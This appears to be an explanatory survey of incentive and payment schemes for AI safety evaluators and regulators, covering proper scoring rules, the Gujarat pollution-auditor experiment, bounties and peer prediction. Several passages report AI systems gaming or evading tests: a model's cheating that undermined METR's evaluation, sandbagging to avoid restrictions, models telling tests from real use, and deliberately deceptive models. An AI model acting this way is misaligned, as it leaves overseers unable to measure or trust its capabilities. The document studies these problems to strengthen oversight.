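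Knowing of only four of the eight skills limited the evaluator's results, and publishing more of the 90 tasks did not raise that limit. With random draws, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of its own came close to the best possible result. Developers that knew of fewer skills did worse.

In a version with 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tests. If it did update them, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss over all rounds was less than 0.1 for the best combinations of *k* and ρ and about 8 for the worst, in which the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly. According to the paper, many benchmarks work this way by default.

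The paper also gives a formula for the best number of tasks to draw per round, but it was only a rough guide in the simulation. With an update rate of 1%, the formula gave about 10 tasks, while 3 worked best in the simulation. At 10%, the formula gave about 12 and 34 worked best, although a wide range of numbers did almost equally well.

The simulation shows that the mechanism works when developers behave as the theory assumes, but no real developer took part, and the tasks measured academic knowledge, not safety. Updating may also be slower in practice. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, so the public has to trust the evaluator.

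### When the developer chooses the test

Evidence-based licences prevent a developer from profiting by choosing a lenient test, because they tie the reward to how often a failing model would pass. A regulator can also penalise vague tests directly.

A developer can profit from a vague test. Suppose the developer and the regulator both think a model is 80% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves any model it thinks is at least 90% likely to be safe. The developer can design a test that every safe model passes and that 44% of unsafe models also pass. A pass raises the probability of safety to 90%, so the regulator approves the model. If the initial probability were 50%, the developer could let only 11% of unsafe models pass. The number of unsafe models that reach the market therefore depends on the initial probability.

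In *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, Gao and Luo (2023) study which decisions a regulator can bring about regardless of the prior. In their model, the regulator commits in advance to a response to every test and result, and the developer then chooses a test. They prove that if a rule's decision for each kind of model stays the same under every prior, the regulator can implement the rule in one standard way, by rewarding tests that fully reveal the truth and answering any inconclusive result with whatever the developer would like least given that result. The response depends on what the result shows, not on which test produced it.

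In the example, the regulator would license a model only after proof of safety. A conclusive test would give the developer an 80% chance of a licence and a vague one no chance, so the developer would choose the conclusive test. The regulator would then approve no unsafe model under any prior.

This works because refusal is the worst outcome for the developer whether or not its model is safe. Gao and Luo show that the regulator can bring about every possible assignment of decisions to models if and only if one outcome is always worst for the developer. This condition also lets a regulator follow the rule without knowing the prior, although in Gao and Luo's model the regulator and the developer both know it and only an outside observer does not. If the worst outcome varied with the type of model, the regulator would need the prior to choose the punishment for an inconclusive result.

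Incentives can fail when no single outcome is worst for the developer regardless of its model's capability. Suppose the regulator must assign each model to general release or to a funded research programme. The developer prefers general release if its model is capable and the programme if it is weak, and the regulator wants the opposite in both cases. A conclusive test then always leads to the outcome the developer dislikes. If the developer thinks its model is equally likely to be capable or weak, an uninformative test gives it an even chance of the outcome it wants, whichever assignment the regulator chooses, so no threat can make it run a conclusive test.

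The larger difficulty for AI is the lack of conclusive tests. Even 528 trials without a failure leave some doubt, so a regulator that refused every model with an inconclusive result would refuse them all. It could instead require the most informative test available and refuse any developer that used a weaker one, but the theorem does not cover that rule. Gao and Luo leave open which rules work for every prior when the developer has a limited choice of tests, and do not know how to handle tests with fixed costs. If the required test cost more than the licence was worth, no developer would run it.

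The regulator must also carry out its threat to refuse a model when the doubt is not obviously the developer's fault. A strict regulator would have had to refuse GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's cheating kept METR from getting a robust result. The threat would give developers a reason to train models not to cheat, but also a reason to make cheating harder to detect.

### Models that hide what they can do

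Deliberate underperformance in a test is called *sandbagging*. A developer might arrange it to avoid stricter rules, or a model might do it without the developer's knowledge. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses the second case, treating the AI system itself as the party with private information. Much of the argument also applies to developers.

The starting premise is that a model can hide a capability but cannot fake one. A model that can break into a secure network can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but a weaker model cannot pass it. A high score therefore proves a minimum level of ability, while a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

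In their example, a human wants an AI system to choose the right number, such as an amount of money to spend. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The system knows it but always aims to exceed it by *b*, its bias. The human cannot check the right amount and can only cap spending, at a level that may depend on the system's test score. A low cap prevents overspending but also blocks needed spending. If the human knows the bias and measures damage by the square of the error, the best cap is 1 − *b*, or the system's own maximum if that is lower.

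Suppose more capable systems are better aligned. A weak system can spend at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.3, while a strong one can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The human wants to cap the weak system at 0.7 and the strong one at 0.9. The strong system gets the higher cap by showing what it can do, so it has no reason to hide its capability. The weak system would also benefit from that cap but can't pass the harder test. The human does as well as if they had known both systems' capability and bias.

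Now suppose more capable systems are worse aligned. The weak system can spend up to 0.9 and has a bias of 0.1, and the strong one can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The human would like to cap the weak system at 0.9 and the strong one at 0.6, but the strong system can get the looser cap by failing the test on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, testing doesn't help the human, and a single cap for all systems is optimal.

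The best common cap depends on the share of each kind of system. It is about 0.84 if 10% are strong, 0.71 if half are and 0.62 if 90% are. The paper is a useful comparison for prior-free rules because its solution uses the designer's beliefs throughout. A human without such beliefs could set the cap at 0.6, which suits the most biased system they consider possible and gives the best worst-case guarantee in this example. The well-aligned system's average squared error would then roughly triple, from 0.009 to 0.027. Bergemann and colleagues leave a general treatment of such robust rules to future work.

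They also cover a mixed case in which systems of middling ability are the most biased. The best rule then gives many of those systems the same cap and loosens it for the most capable ones, which can prove they belong to the better-aligned group. In all three cases, the designer has to know how bias varies with capability, and that relationship is disputed for advanced AI.

Regulation that tightens as measured capability rises creates the incentive to hide capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues point to policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. They cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions, and others in which models distinguished tests from real use well above chance. They add that concealment can arise even if a model doesn't understand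 its situation, because developers who retrain models when they detect misbehaviour will tend to leave the misbehaviour that tests miss.

The example doesn't include payments, which could change the result. If stricter treatment costs a developer at most $30 million, a regulator could pay that amount to any developer that demonstrates the capability. A developer without the capability could not collect the money. But the payment would reduce the cost of building dangerous models, and some developers might build them because of it.

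Random testing avoids that problem. If hiding a capability saves a developer up to $30 million and discovery costs it $300 million, the regulator needs a 10% chance of discovery. An intensive examination that finds hidden capabilities half the time would have to cover 20% of models. If it found them only 5% of the time, examining every model would not be enough. Better access to a model can raise the share of hidden capabilities an examination finds. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues mention research that looks for hidden capabilities by adding small amounts of noise to a model.

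A fine does not directly affect a model that underperforms on its own initiative, but it gives the developer a reason to look for the problem. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that test results will stay informative about deployment only if evaluators allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A regulator can hide from a developer which areas it will test, but this helps little if the model can tell that it is being tested.

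## Paying evaluators when outcomes can be checked

A hidden test is useful only if the evaluator runs it properly and reports what it finds. A flat fee rewards neither, because the evaluator earns it however carefully it tests and whatever it reports. The payer can instead tie the fee to later events if they show who was right, but judgements that no outcome will settle need other methods. A payment rule can also secure honesty without securing effort.

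### Paying for a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays a forecaster according to a stated probability and what then happens. It is *proper* if honesty pays best. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which pays

100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²],

where *r* is the stated probability of a dangerous failure and *x* is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator that believes the probability is *q* but states *r* loses 100(*r* − *q*)² on average, so it does best by stating *q*.

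An honest evaluator can still skip the test and repeat what everyone already believes. Its incentive to run the test is the amount by which the result would raise its expected score. If that amount is smaller than the cost of the test, the evaluator won't run it.

In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of a dangerous failure within a year. A test has a 20% chance of raising that estimate to 46% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 1%. Under the quadratic rule, an evaluator that skips the test and reports 10% can expect a payment of 91, while one that runs it can expect 94.24. Most of the expected payment therefore requires no testing, and running the test adds only 3.24.

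### Tuning the rule to a prior

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the scoring rule that gives the strongest incentive when every payment must stay between fixed limits. They had the grading of students' peer reviews in mind. The best rule offers two options, set so that a forecaster with no new information is indifferent between them. A graph of the expected payment against the forecaster's belief is a V with its kink at the prior probability. The payer needs to know that probability but not how informative the test is.

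In the example, the evaluator chooses between a payment of 100 if the model fails and a payment of 11.1 if it does not. When the probability of failure is 10%, each option has an expected value of 10. After a bad test result, the expected value of the first option rises to 46, and after a good result, that of the second rises to 11. The evaluator can expect to receive 18 on average with the test and 10 without it, so the incentive to run the test is 8.

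The payer learns only whether the evaluator's estimate is above or below 10%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a very small share of a rule like the quadratic one is enough to make the evaluator state its exact estimate.

Now suppose the evaluator knows that the true chance of failure is 2%, and the test moves the estimate to 9% or 0.25%. Both estimates are below 10%, so the evaluator takes the 11.1 option either way and gains nothing from the test. The quadratic rule still gives an incentive to test, but it is only 0.12.

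| Rule (payments between 0 and 100) | Incentive if the chance is 10% | Incentive if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3.24 | 0.12 |
| Two options, kink at 10% | 8 | 0 |
| Two options, kink at 2% | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Half of each two-option rule | 4.41 | 0.71 |
| 7% of the first two-option rule, 93% of the second | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Compared with the quadratic rule, a rule tuned to a prior more than doubles the incentive if the prior is right but weakens it if the prior is wrong. The rule with its kink at 10% gives no incentive if the true chance is 2%. A payer that knows the chance is either 10% or 2% can hedge by mixing the rules tuned to each, and an equal mixture gives a stronger incentive than the quadratic rule in both cases.

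Good testing can also make a tuned rule stop working. If testing leads developers to fix their models and the chance of failure falls from 10% to 2%, the rule no longer pays for testing until the payer notices the change and moves the kink.

Every rule with bounded payments gives evaluators little incentive to test for rare dangers. If the chance of failure, *p*, is at most one half, even a perfect test is worth no more than 100*p* to the evaluator. Under the best rule, either option is worth 100*p* without the test, while an evaluator with a perfect test always picks the winning option and expects 200*p*. So if one model in 1,000 is dangerous and a perfect test costs $100,000, the maximum payment must be at least $100 million for the test to be worth running.

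The average payment need not rise in the same way. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, drop the upper limit on payments and look for the lowest payments that induce an expert to investigate when the expert can never owe money. For a $1 million test in the 10% example, the payer would offer $12.5 million on a failure or about $1.4 million on no failure, and pay $2.25 million on average. In the 2% example, the payment on a failure rises to $70 million, but the average payment rises only to $2.4 million. An evaluator who stands to receive $70 million from a failure would have little reason to help the developer prevent it.

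### Several risks at once

An evaluator usually tests for more than one danger. Letting it choose one area to be scored on after it has finished testing can create a much stronger incentive than averaging its scores across all areas. Suppose there are ten areas, each equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an evaluator that does the work has an independent 10% chance of learning the truth about each. With two-option rules, averaging the scores gives an incentive of 5. Letting the evaluator choose gives an incentive of about 33, because there is a 65% chance that it has learned the truth about at least one area.

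Li and colleagues show that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. But they treat the work as a single decision to test everything or nothing. An evaluator that could test one area at a time would stop once it was sure about one. For that case, they mention later work in which the evaluator must predict several areas correctly to earn the reward.

### Rules that use no prior

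A payer might want a rule that works reasonably well whatever the chance of failure. The quadratic rule can perform arbitrarily worse than the best tuned rule, because it rewards the square of the change in the estimate. For example, a test that moves an estimate from 50% to 49% or 51% is worth 0.01 under the quadratic rule and 1 under a two-option rule with its kink at 50%. But Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best rule that ignores the prior. The tuned rule's advantage therefore comes from information that a payer without a prior doesn't have.

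*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) studies the worst case. The payer knows only the set of situations the forecaster may be in, each with its own starting probability and test quality, and wants the rule that gives the strongest incentive in the least favourable situation. If the set is finite, an efficient algorithm finds the best rule, and its graph is made of straight pieces, like the mixtures in the table.

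The quadratic rule is the only optimal smooth rule when the set of tests grows to include ones that change the estimate by less and less, from any starting point. The incentive for a small change in the estimate depends on how sharply the graph curves there. A rule that curves more in one place must curve less in another, and the worst case is wherever the graph is flattest. The quadratic rule does best in the worst case because its curvature is the same everywhere.

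The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the best rule when the forecaster refines its estimate through repeated pass-or-fail trials. One more trial changes an estimate less when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, but the logarithmic rule curves more there, by just enough to compensate. At an estimate of 1%, an extra trial is worth about 18 times as much under this rule as under the quadratic one, while at 50% it is worth 28% less. The logarithmic rule therefore seems the better choice for rare dangers.

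Chen and Yu limit only the average payment to an honest forecaster, so a single payment can be far below zero. On a scale of 100, an evaluator that states 1% under the logarithmic rule would owe 564 if the model failed, and the debt grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. Allowing negative payments also makes the two-option rule's incentive much stronger. In the 10% example, the evaluator could bet on safety, gaining 100 if it is right and paying 900 if it is wrong, or bet on a failure, gaining 100 if it is right and paying 11.1 if it is wrong. The test would be worth 80 instead of 8. Few non-profit evaluators could pay a penalty nine times their largest possible fee, so a payer would have to hold a deposit or accept the weaker incentive.

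Carroll's *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (2019) considers a payer that knows some of the investigations an expert could carry out but suspects there are others. For example, the expert might have a cheap test that reveals little but earns nearly as much. The payer rewards the expert based on the expert's report and the true state of the world, and can never charge the expert. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* reports that when the payer doesn't know everything the agent can do, the contracts that do best in the worst case are simple.

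The reasoning behind fixed shares for safety work also applies to evaluators. An evaluator paid 20% of the value of the payer's decision wants that decision to be right. This arrangement protects part of the payer's gain only if the gain is never negative and the payer can measure it. A regulator that licenses a dangerous model, for example, would have a large loss to share.

### Evaluators that dislike risk

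Proper scoring rules are designed for an evaluator that cares only about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how the quadratic rule fails when the evaluator is risk-averse. A forecaster that believes an event has a 75% chance can state 75% and receive either 93.75 or 43.75, or it can state 50% and receive 75 for certain. Stating 75% pays 81.25 on average, but a sufficiently cautious forecaster prefers the certain 75.

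If the payer knows how cautious the forecaster is, it can adjust the payments so that the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona assume a standard utility function in which attitudes to risk don't depend on wealth. The strongest incentive again comes from two options with a kink at the prior, and the amounts paid under them depend only on the prior and the degree of caution.

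For an evaluator that values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 41.5, the original two-option rule gives an incentive of only 6 in the 10% example, while the adjusted rule gives 10.9. The adjusted rule pays 100 for a correct bet on safety and nothing for a wrong one. A bet on danger pays 100 if the model fails and 84.8 if it doesn't. This removes most of the risk from betting on danger, but the payer spends about 98 on average, compared with 18 under the original rule. Liu and Saona maximise the incentive within a cap on each payment, not the incentive per dollar, so a payer with a limited budget might prefer the original rule.

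If a payer doesn't know how risk-averse evaluators are, only two kinds of payment rule keep all of them honest. One ignores the forecast. The other, except when a forecaster reports complete certainty, pays a fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. The second kind can reveal whether a probability is above or below 50%, so it would reveal nothing about dangers that are almost always less likely than that.

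### Supplying an outcome

These rules also work only if the outcome can be observed whatever the regulator does with the forecast. If the regulator blocks every model with an estimated risk above 10%, the blocked models never fail in use. An evaluator that correctly warned of danger would collect nothing under the two-option rule, so it would always bet on safety.

When the outcome is missing, the regulator could instead pay the evaluator according to what a second team finds when it studies a random 20% of models in depth. If the evaluator is paid only for the models that are re-examined, each payment has to be five times as large to preserve the incentive. The second team must also be good at finding dangers. If it finds only half of them, an evaluator that believes a model is 46% likely to be dangerous will state 23%, because it is forecasting the second team's finding.

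Scoring rules also assume that the evaluator has no other stake in its report. An evaluator hired by the developer wants to be hired again. Under the quadratic rule, stating 36% instead of 46% lowers the expected payment by only 1, so the prospect of another contract could easily outweigh that loss.

### The auditor trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm hires the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year.

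Under the system's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid around 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers estimated the work would cost at most plants. This suggests that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

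All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers chose half of the plants in each region at random and changed the system for them in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
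4. At the start of the second year, the auditors learned that their pay would depend on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, on which the regulator imposed its harshest penalties.

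The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy had a separate effect in the second year. In the first year, the scheme set no penalty for poor work, although auditors may have expected to lose future assignments.

Applying the design to AI would be harder. A second team can repeat a pollution reading at the same pipe two weeks later, and the law sets a limit for that reading. To check an AI model, the second team would need the same version and access as the first, and the two teams would have to agree on what counts as a failure. Two honest teams' results could differ as widely as METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rule that paid for agreement would penalise one of the teams. Random assignment also works better with many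 interchangeable auditors than with a few specialised ones.

### Bounties and payments that can be withdrawn

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that a bounty scheme, in which a regulator pays evaluators only when they catch an unsafe company, would fail, even though it seems efficient to reward those whose tests work. The paper models a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators. Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see that choice before they decide how safe to be.

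In their main example, good tests cost the private regulator 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor tests cost nothing and catch none. The government offers either a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company or a payment of 1.2 that it takes back if the private regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows the private regulator's expected profit.

| What companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Withdrawable payment, good tests | Withdrawable payment, poor tests |
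|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it is the only case where good tests change what companies do. Under the bounty, a private regulator that invests in good tests deters every violation, so it collects nothing, however large the bounty is. Under the withdrawable payment, the private regulator earns 0.2 by investing and loses the whole payment if it doesn't. The payment works in this case whenever it exceeds the extra cost of good tests.

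Bova and colleagues also simulate 50 private regulators and 50 companies that imitate whoever earns more. With bounties, companies behaved as they would have without a regulatory market. With withdrawable payments, many, but not all, private regulators invested where companies would otherwise have taken risks that were bad for society. If all companies always act safely, a private regulator can save money by letting its tests deteriorate, which companies may later exploit. A much larger payment would keep more private regulators investing but would also slow companies down where the risks are small.

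The case against bounties is stronger if companies can observe the quality of testing, but it doesn't depend on that assumption. If they couldn't observe it, a private regulator would recover the cost of good tests only while enough companies were still unsafe, because a bounty pays only when a test finds a problem. With a bounty of 5 and the same 60% detection rate, at least one third of companies would have to be unsafe.

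The scheme's main weakness is that the government has to discover violations that private regulators miss. If it discovers only one in five, a private regulator with poor tests keeps its payment 80% of the time, so the payment has to exceed five times the cost of good tests. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat could raise the discovery rate, but the government would need its own evaluators to do them.

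### How AI evaluators are paid now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the start of 2026, philanthropy and payments from AI companies funded most of the organisations that assessed the leading models. Each evaluator negotiated a confidential contract with each developer, and outsiders rarely saw the terms. Developers mostly took part voluntarily and could influence what the evaluator examined, when, and what it was allowed to publish.

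These arrangements leave developers with some of the influence that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors. An evaluator funded entirely by a foundation still needs a developer's permission to examine the company's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their conclusions to keep that access. They don't measure how often this happens, and no experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested whether AI evaluators report differently depending on who pays them.

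There are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people who work mainly on the safety of the most capable models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. A regulator that assigned evaluators at random might find only one or two that could do a particular test.

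The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already encourages outside evaluation. Developers that sign it must undergo independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The code makes evaluation more common, but by itself it still lets developers choose their evaluators.

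Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. They see insurers and regulators as especially promising because both want accurate assessments, although an insurer has less interest in accuracy for losses larger than it could pay. A levy could be small, since a rate of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year if developers had combined revenue of $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Several of these researchers work for evaluators, which would gain from more demand for audits.

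They do recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, that contracts use standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and that staff wait before moving between evaluators and developers. They also want a non-profit body to inspect the evaluators and withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work.

With a central fund, the developer would no longer control the fee but would still control access. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit and have its water and electricity cut off. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next evaluation.

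## Paying evaluators when only other evaluators can check them

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could put its instruments on the same pipe. Many judgements in AI safety cannot be checked by measuring again. An evaluator may have to decide whether a model's answer would meaningfully help an attacker, and if no attacker ever uses the answer, no later event will show whether the evaluator was right. The payer can then only compare the evaluator's judgement with those of other evaluators. Payment rules based on such comparisons are called *peer prediction*. Researchers developed them for product reviews, image labelling and students' grading of one another's work.

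### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule is to pay two evaluators whenever they agree. Suppose two evaluators label the same model outputs "harmful" or "harmless". Ten per cent of the outputs are harmful, each evaluator is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Honest evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If both label everything "harmless" without reading it, they agree every time.

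The rule can also reward an evaluator for lying when its partner is honest. If only 1% of outputs are harmful, most "harmful" labels are false alarms. An evaluator that sees harm should then expect its partner to see it too only one time in six, so it earns more by reporting "harmless".

*A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) describes a partial fix from the ESP game, in which two strangers scored points for typing the same label for an image. The game banned the most frequent labels to stop players from relying on obvious words. Someone paying for safety evaluations can't ban "harmless", because it is the right label for most outputs.

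Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction method in 2005. The payer converts each evaluator's label into a forecast of the partner's label and pays for that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the 10% example, an evaluator that sees harm should expect a 50% chance that its partner says "harmful", and one that sees no harm should expect an 11% chance. The payer uses these chances as the forecasts for the two labels, so an evaluator with an honest partner does best by labelling honestly.

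But the payer needs the prior to work out those two percentages. If it uses them when only 1% of models are harmful, an evaluator that sees harm believes there is a 17% chance that its partner will report harm. That is closer to 11% than to 50%, so the evaluator reports "harmless". Even with the right prior, evaluators can earn more by agreeing blindly. Under the quadratic rule, honest partners in the example average 87.5 out of 100, while partners who always say "harmless" get 98.8.

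*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that this is unavoidable when two evaluators give one yes-or-no label each. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to manage without the prior. The payer can ask evaluators to predict what others will say, or compare their labels on several similar items. The best-known version of the first approach, Bayesian Truth Serum, needs a very large number of participants, which AI evaluation does not have.

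### Subtracting chance agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a rule that compares two evaluators' labels across several outputs. The rule pays an evaluator 1 if it and its partner give the same output the same label, and subtracts 1 if its label for a second output matches the partner's label for a third.

In the example, each evaluator labels 18% of outputs "harmful", half of them correctly. Honest labels for two different outputs therefore match 0.18² + 0.82² = 70.5% of the time. Honest evaluators score 0.82 − 0.705, or about 0.115. Evaluators that always say "harmless" score 1 − 1 = 0, and so do evaluators that label at random. The payer can apply the rule without knowing the share of harmful outputs.

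Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium, in which no evaluator gains by changing its behaviour alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Both results hold even if evaluators differ in accuracy. The rule also rewards evaluators for reporting minority views honestly. When 1% of outputs are harmful, an evaluator that sees harm expects its partner to disagree. But the partner says "harmful" about 17% of the time for outputs the evaluator judges harmful and only 11% in general, so the honest label has a positive expected score and "harmless" has a negative one.

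If *p* is the evaluators' accuracy and *h* the share of harmful outputs, the honest score is

2(2*p* − 1)²*h*(1 − *h*).

(The formula printed in the paper leaves out the factor of 2.) The score falls from 0.115 at a 10% share to about 0.013 at 1%. If careful reading costs an evaluator $50 per output, each point must be worth at least $434 at a 10% share and $3,946 at 1%. The average payment need only be $50 in both cases, but some payments are negative. If evaluators can never owe money, the payer has to add one point to every payment, which raises its average cost per output to about $484 at a 10% share and $4,000 at 1%.

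The rule is therefore prior-free, but the payer needs a lower limit on the share of harmful outputs to make the incentive large enough. The payer could raise this share by sending evaluators only the outputs that an automatic filter has flagged. If half of these were harmful, the honest score would be 0.32, but nobody would read the outputs that the filter missed.

### Graded scales and small batches

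Evaluators often need more than two labels, and paying for exact matches can then reward them for merging grades. Suppose two evaluators each grade 80% of outputs as harmless, 10% as minor and 10% as severe. They agree on "minor" for 5% of outputs and on "severe" for another 5%. For a further 6%, one chooses "minor" and the other "severe". Under the rule above, they score 0.20 if they grade honestly and 0.24 if both report every minor case as severe.

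Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. Exact matching was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more possible grades.

Their solution, *Correlated Agreement*, counts two grades as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Minor" and "severe" then match, and honest grading also scores 0.24. The payer has to know which pairs of grades occur together more often than chance, but not how often. Two evaluators and three outputs are enough if both evaluators grade one of the outputs. No combination of strategies pays more than honest grading, and grading without looking at the outputs pays strictly less. However, evaluators in this example can report every minor case as severe without being paid less. A payer that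 doesn't know which grades go together can estimate this from a large batch, but the guarantee is then approximate.

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removes the need for even this knowledge. The payer divides the outputs that both evaluators labelled into two groups. For each group, it multiplies the number of outputs both labelled "harmful" by the number both labelled "harmless", then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The result is the determinant of the group's table of counts, and each evaluator receives the product of the two determinants.

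Misreporting can only shrink a determinant on average. If an evaluator reverses a tenth of its labels at random, each expected determinant is multiplied by 0.8, and its expected payment by 0.64, whatever its partner does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best however the others behave. The method needs two shared outputs per possible label, which is four for a yes-or-no question and ten for a five-point scale.

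| Method | What the payer must know | Outputs needed for two evaluators | Sense in which honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | The prior, including how one label predicts another | 1 | An equilibrium, but blind agreement may pay more |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That evaluators are right more often than not | 3, with 1 shared | No equilibrium pays more |
| Correlated Agreement | Which grades go together | 3, with 1 shared | No combination of strategies pays more |
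| Kong's determinant method | Nothing about the distribution | 2 shared per possible label | Best whatever the others do |

The determinant method is much less suited to rare risks, because the expected payment depends on the square of the honest score. With four shared outputs, the expected payment is 0.0133 of the largest payment when 10% of outputs are harmful, and 0.00016 when 1% are. To cover $200 of careful work, the largest payment would have to be about $15,000 at the 10% rate and $1.2 million at the 1% rate. Kong shows that payments vary less with larger batches.

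*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that any method with comparable guarantees needs at least two shared outputs per label. The evaluators also need scales of the same size. If one uses five grades and its partner only two, no such method can give the first evaluator an average payment above zero.

### Tests with people and language models

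Experiments with human raters give conflicting evidence on whether blind agreement is a problem in practice. Shnayder and colleagues see compelling evidence of it in a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-authors, but Faltings and co-authors found no sign of it in another experiment that year. Raters in the Faltings experiment had many possible answers, which made it harder for them to settle on the same one. If that explains the difference, evaluators who choose between "harmful" and "harmless" are more likely to agree blindly.

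*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer that raises the estimate from 20% to 40% scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that lowers it from 20% to 10% scores about -0.69.

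The experiments used questions from 85 domains and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and retrained it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Language models asked to judge answers directly, a common practice, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

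The theory behind the method counts a model as honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Two models that learned the same falsehood could both score well, because each one's answer would help the expert predict the other's. The main theorem also assumes all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of models can make up for differences in those beliefs.

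Bergemann and colleagues find that a designer could in theory produce any outcome they want by scoring AI agents on their reports about one another. This requires that the agents have distinct beliefs about one another, that rewards cost nothing, and that rewards have no upper limit. Rewards in training may come close to meeting the last two conditions, but fees for human evaluators do not.

### Shared errors, copying and collusion

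All these methods pay for correlation between labels, whatever its cause. In the original example, suppose both evaluators are right 90% of the time but make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together. They agree on every output and score 1 − 0.705 = 0.295, about two and a half times as much as equally accurate evaluators with independent errors. The payer should therefore pair evaluators with different backgrounds and methods. Kong's determinant method can also rank three or more evaluators by quality, but only if their errors are independent given the truth.

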